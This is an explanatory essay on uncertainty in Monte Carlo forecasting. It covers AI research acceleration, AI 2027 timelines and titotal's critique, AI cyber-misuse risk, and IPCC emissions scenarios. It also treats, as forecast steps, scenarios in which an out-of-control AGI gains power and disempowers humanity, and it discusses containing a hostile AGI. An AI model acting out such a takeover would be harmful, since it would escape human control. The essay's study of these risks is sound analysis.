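Many earlier models treat research effort as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research AI produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves,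 the same computing power has to cover more tasks, so the number of automated researchers never grows.

Each kind of progress has to pass a test. Efficiency returns, E, are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Capability returns, C, are the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles. Both must exceed 1:

E = v / r

C = k × s × h / ((1 − σ) × r)

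The six inputs are listed below. Growth rates are in natural-logarithm units per year, in which 0.69 is a doubling every year.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, v | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Four published estimates |
| Growth of research staff, r | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Headcounts at AI companies |
| Growth of time horizons, h | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | METR's trend since 2023 |
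| Share of that growth due to software, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | A published breakdown |
| How quickly longer tasks become rarer, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Human times on METR's tasks |
| How easily tasks substitute for one another, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Models of AI and growth |

The product k × s × h gives the rate at which software progress shrinks the share of research that only people can do. At k = 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The evidence for k is thin. The baseline comes from 15 tasks that take people more than four hours, and including tasks longer than one hour lowers it to 0.52. No direct estimate of σ exists, so Tadepalli borrows a value from a model of AI and economic growth.

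He makes 200,000 draws, choosing the six inputs independently. Efficiency passes its test in 56% of draws and capability in 85%. Both pass in 49%, only capability in 37%, and only efficiency in 7%. If the two results were independent, both would pass in about 48% of draws. The actual share is slightly higher because r appears in both formulas, so a draw with slow staff growth is more likely to pass both tests.

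The baseline value of C, 3.45, exceeds the median draw because the baselines for k and σ are both above the middle of the ranges he samples. This matters little to the final result because efficiency, with a baseline of 1.07, exceeds its threshold by much less than C does, so small changes to the inputs have a large effect.

The treatment of v shows how large that effect can be. The four published estimates are 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the first, which measures how quickly the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen, and a sixth to each of the others. He has a good reason for this, because the first estimate is the closest to what the model needs, but equal weights would lower the baseline to 0.79 and reduce the share of draws that pass the efficiency test from 56% to about 42%.

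The distribution for v is also narrower than the evidence supports. Tadepalli centres it on the weighted average of the four estimates and sets its width to the average of their widths. This leaves out the disagreement between the estimates, which is the variance between scenarios in the mixture formula. If each draw instead picked one of the four estimates according to its weight, then a value from that estimate's range, the lower end of the 95% interval for E would fall from 0.45 to less than 0.1. The share of draws with E above 1 would hardly change, at about 57%, because nearly all the draws that used the lowest estimate would put E below 1, but the others would put it above 1 more often than before.

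The 49% figure shows that the historical data are compatible with either answer. The input distributions span the published evidence, and the figure would be a conditional forecast only if they also described what someone actually believes.

He puts more trust in a comparison between the two tests. Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of draws, and r cancels out of that comparison. Learning the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variance in the outcome, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth pass both tests, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

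The model omits researchers' need for computing power to run experiments, which could stop an acceleration, and research taste beyond the human level, which the AI Futures Project expects to be the main cause of one. In the model, people always have some research left to do, so it can't describe what happens after full automation. Another weakness is in the data, because Tadepalli measures staff growth from late 2022 but the fall in running costs only from April 2024 to November 2025.

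### Multiplying six uncertain steps

Forecasts of harm often break a catastrophe down into steps that must all happen, then multiply their probabilities. Alex Bates, a health economist, used this approach in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay for a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund. Bates asked how likely an out-of-control AGI is to cause an existential catastrophe if somebody invents AGI.

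The steps come from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, asking them for the probability of each step given the earlier ones. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

| Step | Average, everyone | Average, experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
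| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gains the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |

For the simulation, Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to estimate the chance that other civilisations exist. Each of the 5,000 draws picked a respondent at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplied their answers. About half the draws gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% of them gave a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms, was about 1.6%, which Bates presented as the best estimate of the risk.

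A simpler case shows why the geometric mean is so low. Suppose there are two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 90% or 10%. The four possible products are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Their ordinary mean is 25%, but their median and geometric mean are both 9%. One low step is enough to make a product small, and a high step can't make up for it because no probability exceeds 100%. Adding more steps makes it more likely that at least one is low.

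The geometric mean is still the wrong summary if the draws represent degrees of belief. Each of the 5,000 draws is then a scenario with a weight of 1/5,000, and the product of its step probabilities is the forecast conditional on that scenario. The weighted sum of these forecasts is their arithmetic mean. Because Bates drew the step probabilities independently, that mean is close to the product of the average probabilities for each step, which is 18.7%. Uncertainty about the steps spreads out the draws but doesn't make the catastrophe less likely.

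Each draw in Bates's model is a probability, so the mean of the draws, 18.7%, is the probability of catastrophe. A person betting on the outcome should use that figure if they accept the inputs and their independence. Bates argues that the mean misleads, using an example from the writer Scott Alexander in which God flips a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, yet seeing none would be unsurprising. However, that average is a number of civilisations, not the probability that there are any.

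The spread still matters for decisions. If the risk is probably very low but might be very high, finding out which is true could be more valuable than preparing for a moderate risk. Bates recommends research into whether people could contain a hostile AGI, the step on which experts and other respondents disagreed most. This argument depends only on the distribution, so it holds whichever average a reader prefers.

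The distribution combines answers from different people, so many draws describe a set of beliefs that nobody holds. This mixing also hides any tendency for people who are pessimistic about one step to be pessimistic about the others. In the two-step example, suppose half the respondents say 90% for both steps and the rest say 10% for both. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives a mean of 41%, while mixing answers across respondents gives 25%. Bates's survey may show the same pattern, since respondents who gave a single figure for the whole risk averaged 23.2%. Bates acknowledges that the method is very sensitive to correlated inputs.

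To convert the answers to odds, Bates changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%, reasoning that these respondents must have meant "almost certain". For each 0% answer, using 0.1% instead of 1% would lower the geometric mean by about 5% but barely affect the ordinary mean.

Bates also tested other inputs. With answers from only the self-described experts, or with adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35–40% of draws fell below 3%. Merging the six steps into four removed some of the most extreme low values but barely changed the geometric mean. When Bates varied Carlsmith's figures by no more than 1%, the results stayed close to the single calculation, which confirms that the skew comes from the spread in the answers. None of these tests accounts for other routes to catastrophe. The model also covers only one AGI, although people who contained the first might fail to contain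 the next.

### Keeping each expert's judgements together

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate how much AI raises the expected annual damage from cyberattacks, using nine models that cover attackers and targets of different sizes. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of several steps. They avoid mixing different people's answers within a draw.

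The researchers compare three cases for each model. The baseline has no useful AI, the second case has the best AI available in late 2025, and the third has AI that can do every task in two chosen benchmarks. The baseline comes from historical data, including reports by governments and security companies. There are no data linking benchmark scores to real damage, so the other two cases depend on judgement. Experts estimated what value a factor would take if AI could do benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. A cybersecurity expert also reviewed each model.

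Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to take part. They made estimates, discussed them and then revised them. A single model required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so the team used human experts for only one of its nine models. For the other eight, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made estimates while playing five different experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

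The team fits a Beta distribution to each probability. This is a flexible curve between 0 and 1, so it can't produce an impossible value such as 110%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a related distribution called PERT, defined by a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is:

(a + 4m + b) / 6

If an expert's lowest, most likely and highest values for a factor are 10, 20 and 100, the mean is about 32. Multiplying the most likely values of three such factors gives 8,000, but the expected product is nearly 32,000 if the factors are independent. Multiplying best guesses can therefore severely understate the expected damage when the ranges are skewed.

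For each draw, the computer picks one expert at random, with equal chances, and takes every factor from that expert's distributions. The result is a mixture of the experts' forecasts. Suppose one expert thinks AI would double all four factors and another thinks it would change none of them. Each draw then gives either 16 times the damage or no change, with a mean of 8.5 times. If the computer instead picked an expert separately for each factor, the mean would be about 5 times, and many draws would give intermediate values that neither expert would accept.

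The factors also have a common cause, because more capable AI may help an attacker at several steps. The team represents this with a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which quantities depend directly on which others. The factors depend on the benchmark scores, so a change in AI capability affects the factors together. Murray and colleagues say in their methodology paper that they preferred Bayesian networks to simpler fault trees, which handle shared causes and uncertain inputs less well.

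In that paper, the experts' ranges cover their uncertainty about a factor's value but not the factor's random variation. The final distribution therefore describes uncertainty about expected annual damage. Its 90% interval does not apply to the damage in any particular year, which could fall well outside it.

In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 raises expected damage above the baseline, and AI that can do every benchmark task raises it further. In nearly all the models, the distributions also widen as AI improves. No single factor accounts for most of this uncertainty, so much of it would remain even with better data on any one factor.

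In the two models where expected damage falls, the fall may be partly due to how the language model gave its ranges. It sometimes estimated that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but its ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. Leaving out the upper tail of a range can make AI tools appear to reduce damage. In the PERT example, replacing 10–100 with 15–25 lowers the mean from 32 to 20 without changing the most likely value.

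In the one model with estimates from both human experts and a language model, the choice of estimator greatly affected the results. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, and the human estimates of the increase in total damage were in some cases more than ten times the language model's. The human distribution was so skewed that its mean lay above the middle half of the draws. Its tail also became heavier as AI capability increased, while the language model's did not do so consistently.

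The human experts also differed in how they expressed uncertainty. Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. An expert who gives a narrow range far from the others' estimates might know something they don't or might be overconfident, and the sampling gives that expert the same weight either way.

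The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't adapt, both of which tend to raise the estimates. Other simplifications, such as treating each step as either a success or a failure and basing each factor on only one benchmark, could raise or lower them. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They are particularly cautious about rare disasters, because damage per attack probably has a much heavier tail than experts can judge by intuition. A PERT distribution also has a maximum that no draw can exceed. The team suggests modelling these extremes separately and reporting the probability that damage exceeds a given amount.

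## What happens when the model has the wrong form?

If an equation in a Monte Carlo simulation is wrong, every draw shares the error, and the resulting interval doesn't show it. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) estimated the greenhouse gas emissions of AI data centres in 2030 from 5,000 draws of inputs such as how heavily each site runs and how much planned capacity developers build. They held fixed the emissions from each unit of electricity and the rules for calculating each site's power use, so the interval leaves out uncertainty about both.

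If governments keep their current policies, the estimate for 2030 emissions is 68.7 million tonnes, with a 90% interval of 60.8 to 73.9. If electricity grids follow a path to net zero by 2050, it is 48.3 million tonnes, with an interval of 41.6 to 53.9. The two intervals don't overlap, so the choice of grid scenario matters more than all the sampled inputs together. The grid forecasts come from three energy models, and their forecasts differ. Xie and colleagues use the median of the three and leave the differences out of the interval. They say so and report each model's results separately, but a reader who sees only "60.8 to 73.9" will think 2030 emissions are much better known than they are.

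### Three curves for the same trend

The shape of the growth curve is often the least certain part of an AI capability forecast. The best-documented case is the timelines model for AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025 in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence within about a year. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system for every human engineer, each working 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

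The story's dates did not come from the model. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the timelines forecast was mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning, because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting.

The simpler of the two models in the forecast extends METR's trend in time horizons. It starts in March 2025, when the best public system could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. The forecasters then guess what time horizon would indicate a superhuman coder. Lifland's median is 10 years of work, which requires roughly 16.3 doublings, and Jurkovic's is about 1.5 months, which requires roughly 10. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months.

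The rest of the forecast depends on the growth curve. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth (each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before) and 10% to subexponential growth (each doubling takes 10% more time). Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. Both sets add up to 100%, so neither forecaster left any probability for a fourth curve.

| Growth | 10 doublings | 16.3 doublings |
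|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 29 months | 37 months |
| Exponential | 45 months | 73 months |
| Subexponential | 72 months | 168 months |

These times use the median for the first doubling and leave out the model's other adjustments, such as the time needed to make the AI cheap and fast enough. Lifland's higher threshold adds 28 months on the exponential curve but only about 8 on the superexponential one.

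### Why the superexponential curve reaches infinity

Let T₀ be the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. With T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, the first three doublings take 4.5, 4.05 and 3.65 months. The time for n doublings is

S = T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … + T₀(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying S by (1 − α) shifts every term one place along. Subtracting the result from S cancels everything except the first term and the one past the end, so αS = T₀ − T₀(1 − α)ⁿ, and

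S = (T₀ / α) × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so S gets closer and closer to T₀/α without exceeding it. Here T₀/α = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 45 months after March 2025, and the time horizon becomes infinite around December 2028. Solving for the time horizon H after t months, from a starting level H₀, gives

H = H₀ / (1 − t/45)^6.58

At 45 months the formula divides by zero. For later dates it raises a negative number to a fractional power, and the result has no meaning as a length of time.

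The limit T₀/α does not depend on the starting level. If AI systems in March 2025 could only do tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, they would need about 36 more doublings to reach Lifland's threshold. Those doublings would add 13 years on the exponential curve but less than 8 months on the superexponential curve, where the limit would still be 45 months.

The limit is very sensitive to α. It moves to 90 months, or September 2032, at α = 0.05 and falls to 30 months at α = 0.15. The time to reach Lifland's threshold changes less, from 37 months at α = 0.1 to 51 months at α = 0.05, because it includes only 16 doublings, while the limit includes infinitely many.

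### The critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. One complaint was that the forecasters sampled the first doubling time from a distribution but used α = 0.1 in every superexponential draw. The April 2025 text, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, states the 10% rule without deriving it. Elsewhere in AI 2027, titotal found the rough justification that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. That fits the 10% rule, since each step is roughly six doublings and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, but it is a guess about difficulty.

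Titotal also reported that a reader changed the starting time horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved much later, to 2035. The most likely date stayed early because the superexponential draws still had to finish before T₀/α. Those draws made up less than half the total, so the median fell among the slower curves.

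Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast now includes Lifland's reply to this kind of test. He writes that anyone who greatly lowers the starting time horizon should also lower the chance of superexponential growth, because the arguments for it are stronger at long time horizons. That is a fair defence of the 45%, which he chose with 2025 systems in mind. But the test still reveals a weakness, because evidence about what AI can do today has little effect on the forecast date in the superexponential draws.

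The forecasters had two main arguments for superexponential growth. First, METR's time horizons had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024–2025, but every 7 months over the whole period since 2019. Second, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Titotal replied that the recent speedup was based on a few data points and could be a one-time gain from new training methods. Longer tasks might also be harder for AI systems to learn, because far fewer worked examples exist.

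A third argument is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length must have an infinite time horizon. The forecasters found this less persuasive in April 2025 than they did later. They pointed out in a footnote that METR measures the share of tasks an AI completes, not whether it beats a person, so the time horizon stays finite if that share keeps falling as tasks get longer. When the AI Futures Project later relied on the argument, a reader of its blog objected that a superhuman system needs only a time horizon longer than anything one person could achieve in a lifetime.

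Titotal's most damaging evidence is that the data do little to determine the shape of the curve. He fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers and each growing faster than exponentially. One was the forecasters' superexponential curve, with a fitted α of 8.4%. The other never becomes infinite. Both fit the past almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second one of a few months. Lifland agreed that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary and that the model should ideally include uncertainty about it, though he found titotal's alternative less plausible than his own.

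Even the draws labeled exponential did not grow exponentially, because in every draw the model also speeds up progress as AI begins to help with AI research. The labels describe only the trend before that help. Titotal ran the speedup equation backward and found that it implied progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.

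An error in the code, which the forecasters acknowledged in December 2025, explains this. They had meant to interpolate the part of the speedup above 1, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. If AI speeds up research 1.1 times today and 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives, the multiplier halfway there should be

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) = 1.87

The code produced 1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) = 3.06. When run backward, the intended equation falls toward 1 but never below it, while the equation in the code falls toward zero. The error moved the second model's median by about nine months.

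That second model, which Lifland trusted more, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It estimates when AI will master them and adds time for remaining gaps, such as working in very large codebases or without automatic feedback. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores and assumed it would level off near 2.0. Moving that ceiling by 0.25 changed the date by only about half a year. Titotal pointed out that with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5, the score that counts as mastery. He also found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement instead of the fitted curve.

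Lifland has the stronger argument about the ceiling. When the ceiling is fitted to the data, the curve levels off at about 0.5, but reference solutions already score 1.0, so a forecaster has good reason to set a higher one. Lifland did agree that the write-up should have made clear that he and Jurkovic had adjusted the dates.

### What the changes moved

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, before the critique appeared, and he credits Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring the changes. They moved his median for the simpler model from August 2027 to February 2029, and the upper end of his 80% interval from 2039 to 2052. The changes that moved the median latest were:

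| Change to the time-horizon model | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| New equations for diminishing returns to research effort | 13 months later |
| Superexponential growth becomes likelier as time horizons lengthen | 5 months later |
| Uncertainty about how much progress comes from software | 3 months later |
| Uncertainty about α | 1 month later |

The two largest effects come from changes to the model's form. Under the new rule, only 25% of draws start with superexponential growth, and others can switch to it later.

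The last row seems to contradict titotal, who called α one of the most important numbers in the model. Lifland cautions that differences of one or two months could be noise, since each figure comes from 5,000 simulations. We should also expect a small effect, because drawing α from between 0.05 and 0.15 makes some simulations reach his threshold earlier and others later, which barely moves the median. Changing the central value of α would move it much more. The superexponential curve reaches the threshold after 28 months at α = 0.15, 37 months at α = 0.1 and 51 months at α = 0.05. At α = 0, the curve is exponential and takes 73 months.

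The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They withdrew one argument for superexponential growth and later added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Lifland also agreed that a widely shared graph of AI 2027's predicted trend did not represent typical runs of the model. In the graph's caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model used 10%. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters maintain that the problems do not make the model "bad". The AI Futures Project has since replaced that model with the December 2025 model, and says that no model of this kind deserves complete trust.

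Much of the dispute is about what to do when the data can't determine the curve. Titotal would keep the model simple, and he agreed with METR's decision not to fit anything more elaborate than an exponential. Lifland would include every factor he thinks important, even if he has to guess its size. Using only an exponential is also a judgement, because it gives every other curve a weight of zero. Another user of the code reports in *The practical value of flawed models* that they set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspect. Lifland's updated models gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He said the chance would be significantly lower, but still at least 10%, for someone very confident that time horizons have no superexponential trend of their own.

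### When events can come in either order

A model can also have the wrong form because it ignores time. The simulation by Alex Bates described earlier multiplies the probabilities of six steps toward an AI catastrophe. It has no dates, so it can't represent researchers solving alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) before the last step happens. Bates examined this assumption in a companion essay.

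The new model simulates which of three outcomes happens first: an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, researchers solve alignment, or something unrelated, such as a pandemic, destroys civilisation. Each run draws dates from a survey of people interested in AI risk. Bates fixed the probability of each step at its average, so that any change in the answer would come from the new structure. The estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

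The respondents' median date was 2054–2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for a solution to alignment, so a model that used only the medians would always put the catastrophe first. But about 20% of respondents expected alignment to be solved first, and drawing dates from the whole distributions takes their answers into account. The race also covers questions that the multiplication can't, such as how the timing of advanced AI affects the risk. Moving its invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk, because researchers have longer to work on alignment.

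The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. Bates treats alignment as a single discovery that reduces the risk to zero, but acknowledges that it may come in several steps. Some of the probability taken from AI catastrophe also moved to other catastrophes, so the chance of a good outcome rose by less than the AI risk fell. Respondents may have given low probabilities for some steps because they already expected alignment research to succeed in time. In that case, including the race counts the effect of that research twice.

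Other changes of structure would raise the estimate. In 2022 the AI researcher Nate Soares argued that catastrophe may be the default and that several things have to go right to prevent it. Suppose there are six independent steps, each with an even chance of going well. The probability of catastrophe is 1.6% if it requires all six to go badly, but 98.4% if preventing it requires all six to go well. The two models differ only in how they combine the steps, so better estimates of the individual probabilities would not settle which one is right.

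### Mixing several forms

The most direct remedy is to run each plausible form of the model and combine the results in a mixture. Lifland and Jurkovic's three curves are an example. Suppose a forecaster uses Lifland's threshold of 16.3 doublings and lets only the first doubling time vary, with a median of 4.5 months and a spread that matches the range of 2.5 to 9. The chance of reaching the threshold within four years is then about 70% on the superexponential curve, 20% on the exponential and 1% on the subexponential. With Lifland's weights, the mixture is

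0.45 × 70% + 0.45 × 20% + 0.10 × 1% = 41%

Jurkovic's weights would give 38%. A forecaster who moved all the superexponential weight to the exponential curve would get 18%. Moving 10 percentage points of weight between these two curves changes the estimate by about 5 points, so readers can see how much the disagreement about form matters, which a single curve would not show.

The weights are still judgements. Bayesian model averaging sets them partly by how well each model fits the data, which barely helps when two very different curves fit 11 points equally well. Later data may not settle the question either. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* includes the view that progress in 50% time horizons is already well into a superexponential phase. Faster growth would count against a simple exponential, but it could fit the forecasters' curve, a curve that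 never becomes infinite, or a model in which AI helps with research.

A mixture also can't correct an error that all its components share. The three curves all rely on METR's tasks, and on the assumption that some time horizon on those tasks corresponds to a superhuman coder. If work at an AI company requires skills that the tasks don't test, all three may give dates that are too early.

### Drawing the structure itself

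A forecaster can have the computer draw the model's structure along with its other inputs, instead of choosing a few forms and weighting them. The three growth curves correspond to three values of α: 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Drawing α from a continuous distribution would fill in the curves between them, but it would still leave out titotal's second curve, which no value of α produces. Every positive α, however small, also makes the time horizon infinite on some date, so this family of curves contains a strong assumption that drawing α can't test.

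Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, maps the structure of a whole system with a method called cross-impact balance. The analyst lists factors, gives each a few possible states, and scores how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another. A computer adds up the scores and moves factors to their best-supported states until nothing changes or the states start to repeat. In an invented example, slow data-centre construction has a total score of 0. Fast construction gets +2 from high investment and −1 from a shortage of electricity, for a total of +1, so construction is fast. If the shortage contributed −3, the total would be −1 and construction would be slow.

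Usually the analyst fills in one table and treats its scores as known. Ross draws a new table for each run from a range of possible scores, and can widen that range for later periods, when the influences are less certain. Some outcomes that almost never occur with the central table then occur regularly. Ross runs these simulations separately from those with sudden shocks or a deliberately different set of influences, so an analyst can see whether an unusual outcome appears only when the structure is uncertain.

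Ross points out that the share of runs that end in a given outcome is not its probability. The same is true of Tadepalli's draws. The scores are also themselves structured expert judgement. The method can't add a missing factor either, so if the table has no row for export controls, no draw will include their effects. Bates's race has the same limit because it draws the order only of events already in the model.

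### A catch-all for an unsound model

A forecaster can also keep a catch-all for the possibility that the whole model is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out a formula for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses the safety of particle colliders and other cases where experts report extremely small risks. Let X be the outcome and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then:

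P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

This is the law of total probability with two cases. The model supplies only P(X | A), the probability if its argument is sound. Suppose it puts the risk of some AI disaster at 1%, the forecaster is 90% confident in the model, and she thinks the risk would be 20% if the model were unsound. Her overall estimate is

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.009 + 0.020 = 2.9%

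More than two-thirds of the total comes from the case in which the model fails. If she refined the model and its estimate fell from 1% to 0.5%, the total would fall only to 2.45%. Raising her confidence in the model from 90% to 95% would lower the total to 1.95%.

The effect is greatest when the model's estimate is very small. Suppose a calculation puts a risk at 1 in 1 billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is unsound, in which case the risk is 1 in 10,000. The total risk is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated risk. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change this total.

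The 20% is hard to choose because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. If the forecaster leaves that figure open, she gets only a range, as with any catch-all, here 0.9% to 10.9%. To narrow it, she needs evidence that does not depend on the model, such as the record of similar forecasts or a different kind of argument. If she is forecasting a date, she needs a probability distribution over dates for the case in which the model is wrong.

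She must also decide what counts as a sound model. If it means a model with no errors, the formula would give AI 2027's output no weight, because its code contained an error. It is more useful to define A as meaning that any errors are too small to matter for the question. A nine-month error matters a great deal for a question about the end of 2027 but very little for one about 2050, so P(A) for the same model can differ between questions.

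Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for the unknown in two ways. First, the model with the list of gaps includes an extra gap for "unknown unknowns", which Lifland estimated at 5.5 months, with an 80% range of 1 to 30. This gap can delay the superhuman coder but never bring it forward. Second, they gave overall forecasts that included factors outside both models, such as geopolitics and the economy. Lifland's April medians were 2027 and 2028 for the two models and 2030 overall. The median of a mixture always lies between the medians of its parts, so no weighting of the two models could have produced 2030. The later date had to come from his beliefs about futures that neither model included, and he published no separate weight or distribution for those.

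## What happens when every scenario gets the same weight?

Lifland and Jurkovic chose the weights for their growth curves by judgement. Forecasters who see no good basis for choosing weights often give every scenario the same one. This still assumes that the scenarios are equally likely, and that assumption can change the final estimate substantially. The best-documented example comes from climate science.

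In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It called them all "equally valid" and gave them no probabilities. Six modelling teams had built the scenarios from four storylines, without assuming any new policies to limit climate change. In A1, the world economy grows very fast and new technology spreads quickly. A2 describes a divided world with a steadily growing population. In B1, the economy shifts toward services and clean technology, and in B2, countries look for local solutions to environmental problems. The IPCC split A1 into three groups by energy source: fossil fuels (A1FI), mostly other sources (A1T) and a balance of the two (A1B). The other storylines had one group each, making six groups in total.

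### Running every combination

In 2001 the IPCC projected that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100, again without probabilities. Wigley and Raper (2001), in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, tried to work out how probable the different parts of that range were. They took 35 of the emissions scenarios and, because the IPCC had named none as the most likely, assumed that all 35 were equally likely. They then chose distributions for four other inputs to a simple climate model:

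| Input | Distribution | Values used |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 35 scenarios with equal weights | 35 |
| Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles | Lognormal, median 2.6°C, 90% range 1.5 to 4.5°C | 25 |
| Carbon cycle, which sets how much carbon dioxide stays in the air | Scaled to match the IPCC's range for 2100 | 5 |
| Effect of aerosols, mainly cooling by sulphate particles | Lognormal | 5 |
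| Speed at which heat mixes into the deep ocean | Lognormal | 5 |

A fractile is a slice of a distribution that contains a fixed share of its probability. Wigley and Raper cut the distribution for climate sensitivity into 25 slices of 4% each and used the median of each slice, so their values were the 2nd, 6th, 10th and so on up to the 98th percentile. They cut the other three distributions into fifths and used the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles. Then they ran the model on every combination:

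35 × 25 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 109,375 simulations

Each slice of an input has the same probability and each scenario has the same weight, so every simulation counts equally. Unlike Latin hypercube sampling, this method involves no randomness, but the number of simulations multiplies with each new input. A sixth input with five values would have raised the total to 546,875. The method also leaves out the extremes of each distribution. No simulation used a climate sensitivity above about 5.2°C, although 2% of the lognormal distribution lies above that.

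The median warming was 3.1°C, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 4.9°C. Warming fell below the IPCC's range in 1.7% of the simulations and above it in 0.6%. Values near the ends were rare because they required a coincidence, such as very high emissions together with a very sensitive climate. They would still be rare under many other choices of weights, but the exact percentages would change.

Wigley and Raper tested some of their assumptions. When they treated only emissions and climate sensitivity as uncertain, replacing the lognormal distribution for sensitivity with a flat one raised median warming by about 0.2°C. Adding uncertainty about aerosols and ocean mixing moved each end of the 90% interval by only 0.03°C. They ran no similar test on the scenario weights, although they found that emissions contribute about as much as climate sensitivity to the spread in warming.

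The paper says the assumption of equal likelihood "warrants further investigation" and gives two reasons to doubt the high end of its range. Some high-emission scenarios imply severe ozone pollution, which governments would probably try to reduce for health reasons. The scenarios range from about 3 to 8 watts per square metre of extra heat trapped by 2100, and reducing ozone could lower that by up to 1. Climate damage might also slow the economic growth that the high-emission scenarios assume. The interval may also be too narrow, because the scenarios were never meant to span every possibility and the calculation leaves out abrupt climate changes and uncertainty about the model's structure.

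The 0.6% figure is especially sensitive to the weights. The simulations above 5.8°C probably come from a handful of scenarios with very high emissions, so halving the weights of those scenarios would roughly halve the figure.

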